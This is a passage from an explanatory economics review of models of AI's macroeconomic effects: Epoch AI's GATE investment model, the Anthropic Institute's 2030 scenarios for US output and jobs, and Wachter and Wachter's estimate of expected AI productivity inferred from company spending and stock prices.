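GATE contains no companies or investors. An imaginary planner divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips and the two kinds of research, and divides the compute between training and running models. The planner wants to maximize people's well-being over time, which is the sum over all future years of

e^(−(0.05 − 0.0025)·t) · (c^(−0.45) − 1) / (−0.45),

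where t is the number of years from now and c is consumption per person. The 0.05 is a yearly discount on the future, and the 0.0025 allows for population growth. The exponent reflects that money matters less to richer people. An extra dollar for someone twice as rich counts for about 37 percent as much.

The planner also has perfect foresight. It knows in 2025 how much compute each task will require and that AI will eventually do every task. A computer finds the best 160-year plan by starting with one and improving it step by step.

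Economists often start with a planner because well-functioning competitive markets would make the same choices. But assuming a planner removes most of what worries real AI investors. The planner counts every benefit to anyone, whether or not a customer pays for it. It doesn't duplicate training runs, as competing laboratories can, and it can't go bankrupt if the benefits come a year late. It also doesn't need the $50 trillion in annual revenue that Cahn's rule would require.

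### What the planner does

Potlogea and Ho report that AI investment takes 24 percent of world output in the first year of the default run. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model three months earlier, put the figure at 20 percent. The world saves about 27 percent of its output, so the planner has to divert a lot of money from ordinary buildings and machines well before AI produces much.

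In GATE, output grows by more than 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth becomes explosive, above 30 percent a year, when AI can do between 50 and 70 percent of tasks.

The default path reaches growth of 23 percent in 2027, so the automatable share must be around 30 percent by then. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin tested the model in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast, and put full automation in the default run between 2035 and 2040. A straight line between those points gives an automatable share of about half in 2030, roughly where explosive growth begins.

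Bottlenecks still limit output in this boom. If AI could do 30 percent of tasks and never learned another, even unlimited digital workers could raise output to only about 2.5 times its old level. Growth of 20 percent a year would reach that limit in five years. Growth stays high because the planner keeps training larger models, which remove one bottleneck after another.

### Why $25 trillion pays

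Potlogea and Ho attribute the huge investment to the size of the world's wage bill, about $50 trillion a year. If extra spending today brought full automation forward from ten years away to nine, the world would gain a year in which machines do $50 trillion worth of work. Discounted at 5 percent a year, that is worth $31 trillion now. Spending $25 trillion this year would therefore pay for itself if it brought full automation forward by about ten months.

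The result depends on how far away full automation is and on the return investors want. The table shows what a year's gain is worth today:

| Years until full automation | Discounted at 5% a year | Discounted at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $39 trillion | $25 trillion |
| 10 | $31 trillion | $12 trillion |
| 20 | $19 trillion | $3 trillion |

This calculation is much simpler than the model. It understates the gain because output after full automation no longer depends on the number of people, so it soon exceeds what all the world's workers could have produced. It also understates the discount. If consumption per person grows by 20 percent a year, the planner values a dollar next year 27 percent less than a dollar today, because people will be richer by then.

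The spending begins immediately because of the adjustment costs. A planner who waited until 2030 and bought all the chips in one year would pay many times the normal price, so starting early and expanding every year is cheaper.

### Three add-ons

Potlogea and Ho thought these results were too extreme and added three things that hold back investment or growth in reality.

One version of the model assumes that research spills over to competitors, who can copy an idea without paying for it. The planner then acts as if only a tenth of its research money had any effect. First-year investment barely changes, probably because much of that investment goes to chips.

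Another change adds uncertainty. The planner now thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI will never be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks, and finds out only when AI passes that point. With both changes, first-year investment falls from 24 percent of world output to about 15 percent, or roughly $16 trillion. It stays that high because the possible payoff is so large. The uncertainty is also limited, because the planner still knows exactly how much compute each level of automation would take.

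The last add-on keeps workers from changing tasks. By default, people whose work AI takes over move immediately to tasks it can't do yet, which eases the bottlenecks there. If they can't move, they produce almost nothing of value next to unlimited digital workers. The table shows how many times its old level output could reach, with GATE's elasticity and enough time for ordinary capital to catch up:

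| Share of tasks with unlimited digital workers | If people move to the other tasks | If they cannot move |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 |

With all three add-ons, output grows by 12 percent a year when AI can do 40 percent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew in their best years. Growth still becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho had expected the add-ons to slow growth more, and concluded that fast growth was possible in a wider range of circumstances than they had thought.

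### The model and what happened

In 2025 the world invested a little under $300 billion in AI, about 1 percent of what the planner would have spent. In 2026 it invested about $1 trillion, or 4 percent. World output is growing by less than 3 percent a year, so it will not grow by 23 percent in 2027. In June 2025, Potlogea and Ho called such growth extremely unlikely, and Benzell and Fradkin put the chance of growth above 20 percent in 2027 at about one in a thousand.

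The growth forecast adds little to the evidence against the model, because it depended on investment that nobody made. Epoch AI says that GATE's results are conditional on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts, and that the first years of a simulation can differ a lot from reality because the planner starts immediately on the best plan it can find. This leaves open why real investors chose to spend so much less.

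One possible answer, which Potlogea and Ho take seriously, is that investors are making a mistake. They argue that if GATE is even roughly right, the world is investing too little in AI, not too much, as people who call the spending a bubble believe. They suggest that investors may dislike risks they can't put a number on, expect the future to resemble the past, or copy one another. But they also list reasons for investing less that wouldn't be mistakes: companies capture only part of the benefits, governments may restrict AI or tax its profits, and automating physical work may cost more than the model allows. They admit that they can't tell which reason matters most, and that investors may see flaws in the model that they themselves have missed.

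Reasons other than mistakes could account for the whole gap. A year's head start on full automation would be worth $31 trillion. If investors think there is a 20 percent chance that full automation will arrive in ten years, and expect the owners of the hardware to collect a quarter of the value, the head start is worth about $1.5 trillion to them. If they also want a return of 15 percent instead of 5, it is worth about $600 billion. The 20 percent and the quarter are only illustrations, but the resulting amounts are close to what companies now spend. Investors could therefore accept everything GATE assumes about compute and still have no reason to invest $25 trillion.

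The argument for more investment is stronger for society as a whole, which also gains what customers save. But society bears the harms too. Ben Golub, an economist whose review Epoch AI published, points out that AI developers don't pay for the risks of political instability, biological hazards or losing control of weapons. Companies may also spend too much in a race to win a monopoly. He therefore doubts that AI research gets too little money, and suggests that slowing it down might be good for society. Potlogea and Ho agree that such harms count against their argument.

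### Slow adoption and missing robots

Golub recommended the paper for publication. He praises its distinction between hardware advances, which improve only new chips, and software advances, which improve all of them. His one real disagreement is with the description of digital workers as labor that the world accumulates. He thinks the world accumulates algorithms, software and specialized hardware, and people switch the workers on and off as needed. He also considers the fixed ρ a significant limitation. An AI model that today makes an experienced lawyer more productive might later manage or replace her, so how well people and AI complement each other will change as AI improves. He thinks many of the results might not hold if ρ could change over time or differ across the economy. He also asks for a fuller discussion of how ignoring new tasks for people, such as taking part in trials of drugs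 that AI develops, weakens the results.

Benzell and Fradkin object to using the same elasticity for every pair of tasks. A single value would have to describe both how well hedge trimming substitutes for bus driving and how much a haircut depends on a hair wash. Benzell thinks most tasks are easy to substitute, but the few that aren't will hold back the economy, so he advises users to choose a lower elasticity than the default.

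Their larger complaint is that the model leaves out the slow parts of automation. In GATE, a digital worker can do any task it has the compute for, including mining and surgery, and employers start using it immediately. In reality, physical work also requires robots, which take time to build. Fradkin compares this to electric cars, which still have not replaced the existing fleet. Benzell assumes that AI could take over about a quarter of all work without new equipment, because people can do that work remotely. For growth to exceed 20 percent in 2027, AI would have to take over practically all of that work by then. In its announcement, Epoch AI also cites the omission of robots as a cause of unrealistic results, including the enormous first-year investment.

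Every setting available in the online version produces a boom, so the model's results are weak evidence that fast growth is likely. When Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings, world output still grew by 10 percent a year in 2030. When Fradkin narrowed the range of compute over which automation happens from 55 percent to 40 percent of the distance to full automation, the boom came in 2028 instead of 2027.

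Benzell also thinks users should set the savings rate themselves, rather than having the model's planner choose it. Governments can change how much the world saves by running deficits, and automation would move income from workers to owners of capital, who may save more or less of it. Competition would also waste some compute, because about five laboratories train similar models. Dividing the training compute by five would lower the automatable share by about 10 percentage points, or delay automation by around a year at recent rates of progress.

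### The case that GATE is too cautious

Some AI researchers have the opposite complaint, because they expect AI to take over the research that improves AI, which could make software thousands of times as efficient within a year or two without many new chips. This can't happen in GATE under realistic conditions, because research in the model depends on spending, with sharply diminishing returns. If the planner spent 100 times as much on software research, efficiency would at first grow by about 130 percent a year instead of 70 percent. According to Potlogea and Ho, software could improve much faster than that only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000 percent.

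GATE also holds total factor productivity constant, so AI never makes discoveries outside its own field, such as a better battery or a cheaper way to make steel. Erdil and colleagues left such discoveries out partly because including them can make consumption infinite, and the planner then has no best plan to find. Benzell and Fradkin agree that this makes the model too pessimistic in one respect. AI that runs a warehouse's heating more efficiently, for example, raises output without replacing a worker.

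Because discoveries take years to raise output, this omission probably matters less before 2030 than the missing robots and slow adoption.

### GATE's estimate for 2030 without the planner

The link between compute and automation doesn't depend on the planner, so it can be applied to real-world compute growth. If the largest training run keeps growing tenfold every two years and software improves by 70 percent a year, as in GATE, effective training compute grows about 5.4-fold a year. The automatable share would then start rising in 2028, pass 30 percent early in 2030 and reach about 40 percent by the end of that year.

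Under GATE's default settings, AI could do a large share of the world's work by the end of 2030 even without $25 trillion a year of investment. But this estimate is very sensitive to how much computation full automation takes. With the same growth of compute, the share AI could do by then is about 90 percent if full automation takes 10^33 operations, and still 10 percent if it takes 10^41.

The threshold is also questionable. Erdil and colleagues set it by assuming that AI would begin to automate much more after about a decade of growth in compute at the current rate. But in the model, better software and longer running times also count toward the threshold, so AI reaches it in a little over three years. The share at the end of 2030 would be about 20 percent if software progress didn't count, and still 10 percent if longer running times didn't count either.

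## Three scenarios for 2030 from the Anthropic Institute

GATE calculates what AI can do from the amount of compute and assumes that employers start using AI for that work immediately. The Anthropic Institute, which belongs to Anthropic, published a model in September 2026 that does not include compute. Its users choose how much work AI can do in 2030 and how often people use it for that work, and the model calculates the effects on output, wages and unemployment in the United States. Five people wrote the paper on the model, including Anton Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, and Charles Jones, who also co-wrote the paper on weak links.

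In July, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Acemoglu, signed an open letter calling for research into AI's likely economic effects (Fortune, 2026). Korinek and colleagues responded to the wide range of opinion with three scenarios, which they call modest, substantial and extreme, without assigning probabilities to them.

### The assumptions

Output in the model depends mainly on four numbers. Reach is the share of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay, that AI can affect. Use is the fraction of cases in which people use AI for such a task. If AI can review contracts and lawyers give it four out of every ten contracts, use is 40 percent. The other two numbers are the cost saved each time AI is used and the fraction of cases in which AI replaces the worker instead of assisting them. The values for 2030 refer to the start of that year.

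| | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Use | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks done with AI (reach × use) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Cost saved each time | 26–36% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Cases in which AI replaces the worker | 50–90% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Tasks AI does alone | about 1% | 2% | 9% | 27% |

In the extreme scenario, people use AI for 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 percent of all the work that employers used to pay people for. All of this is cognitive work, which in the model means management, professional, sales and office jobs. These jobs make up 62.4 percent of US employment, so AI is used for about 48 percent of cognitive work. AI does nine-tenths of the 30 percent alone, so 27 percent of all paid work is automated.

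The replacement figures have some basis in current use. In about half of the conversations on Claude's website, the user hands over the whole task. Among businesses that connect Claude to their own software, the share is about three quarters. The cost savings start near the results of field trials. Even the extreme scenario assumes that productivity only slightly more than doubles, well below the fivefold speedup estimated from conversations with Claude.

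Korinek and colleagues also assume a different rate of new tasks for people in each scenario. In the modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that AI takes over, which is about the American average from 1987 to 2017. In the substantial scenario, one appears for every four, and in the extreme scenario, none do.

### How automation raises output

Suppose AI takes over a task and costs exactly as much as the worker did. The employer gains nothing, but the worker is now free to produce something else, and the economy has added the equipment that does the old task. Output rises because there is more capital. Any cost saving comes on top of that. For the substantial scenario, the main effects on output per worker are approximately:

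| Effect | Calculation | Percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI becomes cheaper | 0.12 × 0.45 | +5.4 |
| Capital takes over tasks, after allowing for new ones | 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.75 | +6.8 |
| Cheaper AI needs less capital | 0.5 × 0.12 × 0.75 × 0.45 | −2.0 |
| Capital becomes more expensive | 0.5 × ⅔ × 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | | +8.6 |

The 0.45 is the 36 percent cost saving expressed as a logarithm, and the ⅔ is capital's share of income divided by labor's. The exact solution, which also allows for higher unemployment, is a GDP gain of 8.3 percent. Total factor productivity rises by only 3.1 percent. Most of the rest comes from additional capital, so the gain depends on somebody paying for that capital.

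The 0.5 in the table is the elasticity of substitution, so bottlenecks limit the gains here too. Korinek and colleagues apply the same low value to AI's and people's versions of a single task. That makes an AI-reviewed contract a poor substitute for a lawyer-reviewed one, which is hard to believe if both reviews are equally good. With easier substitution, customers would shift more spending to the cheaper version.

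### Results for 2030

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the last year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
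| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, Brown (2026) puts US output without AI at $33.6 trillion in January 2030. Anthropic's interactive version of the model, *What will our economic future look like?*, gives output in the three scenarios as $34.1 trillion, $36.3 trillion and $44.4 trillion, in 2025 prices.

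The modest result is slightly above Acemoglu's estimate. The substantial scenario is close to what banks and consultancies were forecasting in 2023, and its 5.4 percent growth would exceed the 4.7 percent of 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Growth in the extreme scenario would be faster than any the United States has had since the Second World War, though it is half the rate economists call explosive. The gain in the substantial scenario is twice what Jones and Tonetti calculated for 2040 in the draft that Coey quoted. Both models include bottlenecks, so the difference comes largely from their assumptions about how fast automation will spread.

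In the extreme scenario, the country's workers together earn almost the same amount as they would have without AI, because the economy's growth offsets their smaller share of it. Total pay falls by 31 percent for cognitive workers and rises by about the same dollar amount for other workers, while the owners of capital get the entire increase in GDP. Their rate of return rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent because the income is spread over much more capital. All capital in the model earns the same return, so data centers earn no more than warehouses.

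Unemployment rises because people who lose office jobs have trouble getting other kinds of work. How much it rises depends on how readily wages adjust. If cognitive wages adjusted immediately in the extreme scenario, they would end up 42 percent below their level without AI, and unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6 percent. If wages hardly adjusted, 24 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. GDP would still be 29 to 37 percent higher than without AI.

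### Why faster research adds little

In this model, AI adds little to growth by 2030 through faster science, which is where many people who expect very fast growth think it will come from. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas that make workers more productive is 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would be without AI.

The effect is small because AI helps research only by enlarging its budget. The model gives research the same share of GDP with and without AI, so when AI makes the economy 32 percent larger, the research budget is 32 percent larger too. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67 percent a year to at most 2.2 percent. The economy reaches this size only at the start of 2030, which leaves little time for extra ideas to accumulate. Each new idea also makes the next one harder to find. If the budget stayed 32 percent larger, the stock of ideas would eventually be 10 percent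 larger, but that would take decades.

Research doesn't improve AI in the model either, so any progress AI makes by improving itself has to be included in the assumed reach and cost savings. According to Anthropic, the extreme scenario would probably require self-improving AI. The scenario therefore assumes that AI transforms AI research but barely affects any other science. This is defensible up to 2030, since new drugs and materials take years to test and produce, but it would be hard to defend for the following decade.

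Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute, conceded at the annual meetings of the IMF and the World Bank in October that the $44 trillion figure sounds "very outlandish". He said that growth on this scale would require new industries and inventions. In the paper, however, nearly all of the growth comes from doing existing work more cheaply and adding capital. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026), which reported Clark's remarks, presented the figure as Anthropic's forecast, though it comes from the most extreme of three scenarios.

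### The investment each scenario needs

In the model, the country's capital, including buildings, machines and everything else that produces income, is worth about 3.5 times yearly output. Without AI, that would be about $117 trillion in 2030. Korinek and colleagues give the extra capital in each scenario as a percentage of this, which converts to dollars as follows:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
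|---|---|---|---|
| Extra capital by 2030 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 56.3% |
| In dollars | $2.7 trillion | $16 trillion | $66 trillion |
| Average per year from mid-2026 | $0.8 trillion | $4.6 trillion | $19 trillion |

Goldman Sachs puts AI investment in the United States at $581 billion in 2026. The modest scenario needs somewhat more than that each year, and the substantial scenario about eight times as much.

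The extreme scenario is hard to finance. Most of the growth comes at the end, so in 2029 the capital stock would have to grow by roughly $35 trillion. That is more than four-fifths of what the United States would produce that year, and nearly as much as the world would save. The model doesn't rule this out because it doesn't specify who saves the money and allows some of it to come from abroad.

The model doesn't separate compute from other capital, so these amounts aren't forecasts of data center spending. Part of the increase is the ordinary buildings and machines that a larger economy needs. The model's capital also lasts much longer than chips do. Without AI, a dollar of it has to earn 11.5 cents a year, while a dollar of servers with a six-year life has to earn about 23 cents to give the same return. A smaller stock of servers could therefore produce as much, though its owners would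 have to replace it more often.

A better comparison with today's hardware spending is what customers pay for work AI does on its own. In the substantial scenario, AI takes over 9 percent of paid work, which would otherwise cost 5.4 percent of GDP. AI does that work for less, and although customers buy more of it, the share still falls to about 4.4 percent of GDP, or $1.6 trillion a year. The same calculation gives $350 billion in the modest scenario and $5.2 trillion in the extreme one. Under Cahn's rule, American customers alone would support steady hardware spending of about $0.2 trillion a year in the modest scenario, $0.8 trillion in the substantial one and $2.6 trillion in the extreme one.

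Companies are already spending about a trillion dollars a year on AI hardware worldwide, which requires $2 trillion in yearly revenue. In the substantial scenario, the United States would provide four-fifths of that. In the modest scenario, customers worldwide would pay about $1.4 trillion even if every other country adopted AI as fast as the United States. These estimates leave out payments for AI that only assists workers, and AI companies wouldn't receive all of the money they count. Even so, today's spending looks much more like a bet on the substantial scenario than on the modest one.

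The GDP gains also depend on how readily investors supply capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3 percent for every 1 percent increase in what it costs to rent capital. They admit that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would provide, but argue that investors around the world finance AI hardware and that companies can build it in a year or two. They also tried other values:

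| Growth of capital per 1 percent increase in its rental price | GDP, substantial | GDP, extreme | Average wage, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | +6.4% | +21.3% | −9.2% |
| 3% | +8.3% | +32.4% | +9.7% |
| 6% | +9.1% | +37.2% | +18.3% |
| Unlimited | +10.0% | +43.3% | +30.1% |

If the supply of capital expands slowly, the GDP gain in the extreme scenario is a third smaller, and the average worker earns less than they would without AI. The supply of power plants and memory chips is already hard to expand quickly, which makes the lower values more plausible for AI hardware than for capital in general.

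### How fast AI would have to spread

Since only the product of reach and use affects the results, the simplest test of each scenario is how fast that product must grow. From 1.4 percent of tasks in mid-2026, it must multiply by 1.35 each year in the modest scenario, by 1.85 in the substantial one and by 2.4 in the extreme one. Korinek and colleagues assume that reach and use both follow S-shaped curves, which give these intermediate values:

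| Share of all tasks done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| Start of 2028 | 2.2% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Start of 2029 | 3.0% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| End of 2030, if the curves continue | 5% | 18% | 42% |

The increase in reach is less demanding than it looks because it mostly requires people to use AI more. The 14 percent counts tasks for which people already use Claude, while the values for 2030 come from ratings of what language models could help with. Some of those ratings were already near 50 percent in 2023.

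If AI use kept following each scenario's curve, it would go from 10 to 90 percent in about six years in the extreme scenario, nine in the substantial one and nineteen in the modest one. Most important technologies have spread more slowly. Even the modest scenario has AI spreading faster than electric motors did in American factories. Motors provided about 5 percent of the factories' mechanical power in 1899 and took roughly two decades to reach half. AI use would go from 5 to 50 percent in four years in the extreme scenario and thirteen in the modest one.

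Some technologies spread faster. Iowa farmers went from planting hybrid corn on about 10 percent of their corn land to about 90 percent in roughly four years, according to research by the economist Zvi Griliches cited by Korinek and colleagues. But farmers could switch seeds without reorganizing the farm, while factories had to change their layout to get the full benefit of electric motors. AI might spread more like hybrid corn if it works like a new colleague, and more like electric motors if companies have to rebuild their procedures to use it.

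Korinek and colleagues concede that past technologies spread much more slowly than they assume, but point out that people have recently taken up language models even faster than that. The comparison is of limited use, because trying a chatbot is easier than letting it do 60 percent of the work it can do. In an NPR report on the model, carried by Michigan Public (2026), Clark predicts that the technology will keep improving very quickly but will enter the economy more slowly than people think.

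It isn't yet possible to tell from the labor market which scenario is closest. In July, Peter McCrory, who also co-wrote the paper, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). That fits both the modest scenario and the beginning of the extreme one, because almost all of the difference between them appears after 2027. Korinek told Brown that the next year or two should show how quickly AI is improving and spreading, but by then companies will already have had to order much of the hardware for 2030. The starting figure of 1.4 percent is also a rough estimate, and an error of one or two percentage points would be as large as the gap between the modest and substantial scenarios in mid-2027.

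### What Americans expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for the paper. The company asked them when AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. It also asked how much people would use AI, how much time AI saves, whether AI would work alone and how long displaced workers would need to find new jobs.

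| | Median answer | Nearest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 44% (six of the eight tasks) | Extreme |
| Use | 40% | Substantial |
| Time saved | about a third | Substantial |
| Cases in which AI replaces the worker | 47% | Modest |
| Time to find a job in a new occupation | about eight months | Between substantial and extreme |

Korinek and colleagues ran the model separately for each of the 3,259 people who had answered every question about 2030. The median result was a GDP gain of 8.6 percent and unemployment of 4.6 percent, very close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the GDP gains ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About a tenth of respondents held views in line with the extreme scenario.

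Nobody asked the respondents to forecast GDP, so the agreement with the substantial scenario is less impressive than it sounds. The question about time savings was about today's AI, but Korinek and colleagues use the answers as the gain in 2030. If respondents expect AI to improve, this makes the result too low.

The figure for reach, however, may be too high. The median cognitive worker's answers about the eight tasks imply that AI will be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. But when the survey asked cognitive workers about their own jobs, the median answer was only 27 percent of their hours. That would put reach at about 17 percent of all work, below even the modest scenario. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, or they may know more about their own jobs than about a list of tasks. Respondents also disagree widely, with 39 percent expecting AI to make a Nobel-level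 discovery by 2030 and 40 percent saying it never will.

### What the scenarios leave out

The model covers only the United States and lets AI affect only cognitive work. Korinek and colleagues leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. Good robots would raise output further, but they would also undercut the wages of electricians and nurses, which rise by a third in the extreme scenario because only people can still do that work.

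The model also has no recessions or financial crises, so it doesn't capture how job losses reduce spending, which can cause more job losses. Gizmodo criticized it for omitting a possible AI bubble and collapse. This is the most serious gap for judging the hardware spending. If investors lost confidence in 2028, they would stop supplying the extra capital that produces most of the GDP gain, and the substantial scenario could fail even if AI kept improving. The model also omits the temporary boost to demand from building data centers.

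Economists who read a draft, including Acemoglu, raised further objections, which Anthropic summarizes without attributing them to individuals. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others said the modest one understates what is already visible in the data. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI will shrink, since cheaper work can attract more customers. More than one thought the paper might underestimate how much AI will speed up technological progress.

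Anthropic profits if companies and investors expect AI to do a lot of work, and the starting value for reach comes from records of its own product. Korinek and colleagues say the paper's views aren't necessarily Anthropic's. Because they publish their equations and let anyone change the assumptions, the company's financial interest matters less for the calculations than for the choice of scenarios. An extreme case with a precise dollar figure attracts attention even if it is unlikely.

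## What company spending implies about expected growth: Wachter and Wachter

Users of the Anthropic Institute's model choose their own assumption about how far AI will spread. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and her brother Jonathan Wachter, who works at the hedge fund Point72, tried to infer the answer from what companies spend. Economists call this method revealed preference, because it infers people's beliefs from their choices. In June 2026, Wachter and Wachter calculated that productivity in the AI sector must rise by a factor of about 2.7 if the five hyperscalers are not wasting their shareholders' money.

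### From $2,452 billion to a factor of 2.7

Wachter and Wachter describe the AI sector's output with the formula

output = z^(2/3) · K^(1/3),

where K is the value of its data centers and equipment and z is its productivity. Each additional server adds less output than the one before, so companies keep buying until one more dollar of equipment earns only its user cost. In this formula, the amount of capital at which they stop is proportional to z. If companies want 2.7 times as much capital as before, they must expect 2.7 times the productivity.

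The five companies' spending was flat in 2022 and 2023, which suggests that they were mostly replacing what wore out. If a quarter of their equipment wears out each year, the $155 billion they spent in 2022 implies a stock of 155/0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 through 2027 they will have spent $2,452 billion, counting the forecasts for the last two years. Wachter and Wachter assume that productivity jumped by a factor m just before 2024 and that the companies expanded immediately. The money then pays for three things:

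| | Formula | Amount if m = 2.69 |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a quarter of the old equipment in 2024 | 0.25 × 620 | $155 billion |
| Expanding the stock in 2024 | (m − 1) × 620 | $1,047 billion |
| Replacing a quarter of the larger stock in each of the next three years | 3 × 0.25 × m × 620 | $1,250 billion |
| Total | | $2,452 billion |

Dividing the total by 620 gives 2452/620 = 1.75m − 0.75, and therefore

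m = (2452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 = 2.69.

The return that investors require doesn't appear in this formula. If they require 15 percent a year, each dollar of equipment must earn 40 cents, both before and after the jump. A higher required return would reduce the capital companies want by the same percentage before and after, so the ratio would not change. But the formula holds only if the required return has stayed the same since 2022. If investors now accepted 10 percent instead of 15, companies would want 22 percent more capital without any gain in productivity, and the implied factor would be 2.2. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has risen, if anything, which would make the factor larger.

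The 2.7 figure applies only to the AI sector, which Wachter and Wachter put at 3.1 percent of US output before the boom. Jessica Wachter noted in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026) that some readers had applied it to the whole economy. The productivity jump alone adds 2.9 percent to total GDP, and the new data centers bring the gain to 5.4 percent. Acemoglu's ten-year estimates are 0.66 percent for TFP and 1.16 percent for GDP, so the spending implies a gain four to five times as large as his. Wachter and Wachter call the difference an order of magnitude, but they compare their GDP figure with his TFP figure.

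The result is less surprising in dollars. At 40 cents a year per dollar, the additional $1,047 billion of equipment must earn about $420 billion a year, not far from the $475 billion that Goldman Sachs calculated.

The step from capital income to GDP is more doubtful. Wachter and Wachter assume that a third of the AI sector's output goes to the owners of its capital, as in the economy as a whole, so $420 billion of capital income means about $1.3 trillion of output. Data centers employ few people, so their owners probably get a larger share. If they got two-thirds, the same spending would imply a GDP gain of less than 3 percent. The companies also sell worldwide, and $1.3 trillion is only about 1 percent of world output.

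### Three scenarios

Wachter and Wachter then assume a 50 percent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030, each multiplying AI productivity by 2.7.

| | Before the boom | Moderate | Transformative | Singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further booms | – | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Assumed probability | – | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Installed capital | $0.6 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $4.7 trillion | $12.8 trillion |
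| Yearly spending in the long run | $155 billion | $441 billion | $1,186 billion | $3,192 billion |
| AI share of output | 3.1% | 8.0% | 19.0% | 38.7% |
| Added GDP | – | 5.4% | 19.7% | 58.2% |

Added GDP is a one-time increase in the level of output, measured after companies finish building and assuming no booms after 2030. The paper's abstract gives the 58 percent as growth "by 2030", while its introduction gives about 40 percent for the same scenario. The lower figure fits what the formulas imply for 2030, when companies would still have many of the data centers left to build. Despite the scenario's name, even 58 percent is only about 8 percentage points a year from 2024 to 2030, far below what economists call explosive growth.

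Spending is the same in all three scenarios until 2028. If companies could build instantly, they would spend $1.7 trillion that year to be ready for a possible boom. In 2029 they would spend $5.8 trillion if the boom came and $0.7 trillion if it didn't. After two years without a boom, they would own more equipment than they could use profitably. Real companies can't adjust that fast, so in the main version they each year close only a third of the gap between the capital they have and the capital they want. With this limit, spending in the singularity scenario climbs to nearly $4 trillion in 2030.

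The moderate scenario would be very bad for chip companies. Spending would fall from $1.1 trillion in 2027 to $441 billion a year, because the hyperscalers would only be replacing what wears out. The $1.2 trillion that analysts forecast for 2030 is almost exactly the long-run spending in the transformative scenario, so in this model, spending can stay at that level only if there is a second boom as large as the first. Amodei's "multiple trillions" fit the singularity scenario, and Aschenbrenner's $8 trillion would require one more boom after that.

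The AI sector's additional output is about $1.3 trillion a year in the moderate scenario, $4.7 trillion in the transformative scenario and $14 trillion in the singularity scenario. If all of that output replaced existing work at the same cost, AI would do about 3, 9 and 28 percent of the world's paid work. At a third of the cost, AI would have to do about 8, 28 and 84 percent.

Wachter and Wachter add the AI sector's entire gain to GDP and leave the rest of the economy unchanged. This is too optimistic if the people AI replaces can't find equally productive work. Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the approach is also too pessimistic in one way, because it leaves out what other industries gain from cheaper AI.

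### What stock prices imply after 2030

For the years after 2030, Wachter and Wachter take the probability of a boom from the stock market. If a company's dividends grow at a steady rate, the value of its shares follows from

dividend yield = required return − growth rate.

In May 2026, S&P 500 companies paid dividends worth 1.06 percent of their share prices. Inflation-protected government bonds yielded 2.7 percent, and Wachter and Wachter assume that investors want 5 points more from stocks, or nearly 8 percent. Investors who pay today's prices must then expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year after inflation. A boom adds 169 percent to AI productivity, so a boom probability of about 4 percent a year (0.07/1.69) gives that growth on average.

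The results vary widely around the average. In 44 percent of the simulations, no boom occurs between 2030 and 2050. In simulations that start from the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30 percent to GDP by 2050, and the middle 80 percent of results range from 5 to 58 percent. In those that start from the singularity, the average is 231 percent.

The 4 percent figure depends heavily on assumptions that have little to do with AI. If investors want only 3 percentage points more from stocks than from bonds, the figure drops below 3 percent. Companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares, which the dividend yield leaves out. The calculation also attributes the expected dividend growth of every company in the index, including banks and supermarkets, to AI booms.

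It also assumes that today's prices reflect no chance of booms in 2029 and 2030. At 50 percent odds, AI productivity would more than triple on average in those two years. If investors believed in such odds, today's prices would already include the expected gains from those booms, and so would imply less growth after 2030.

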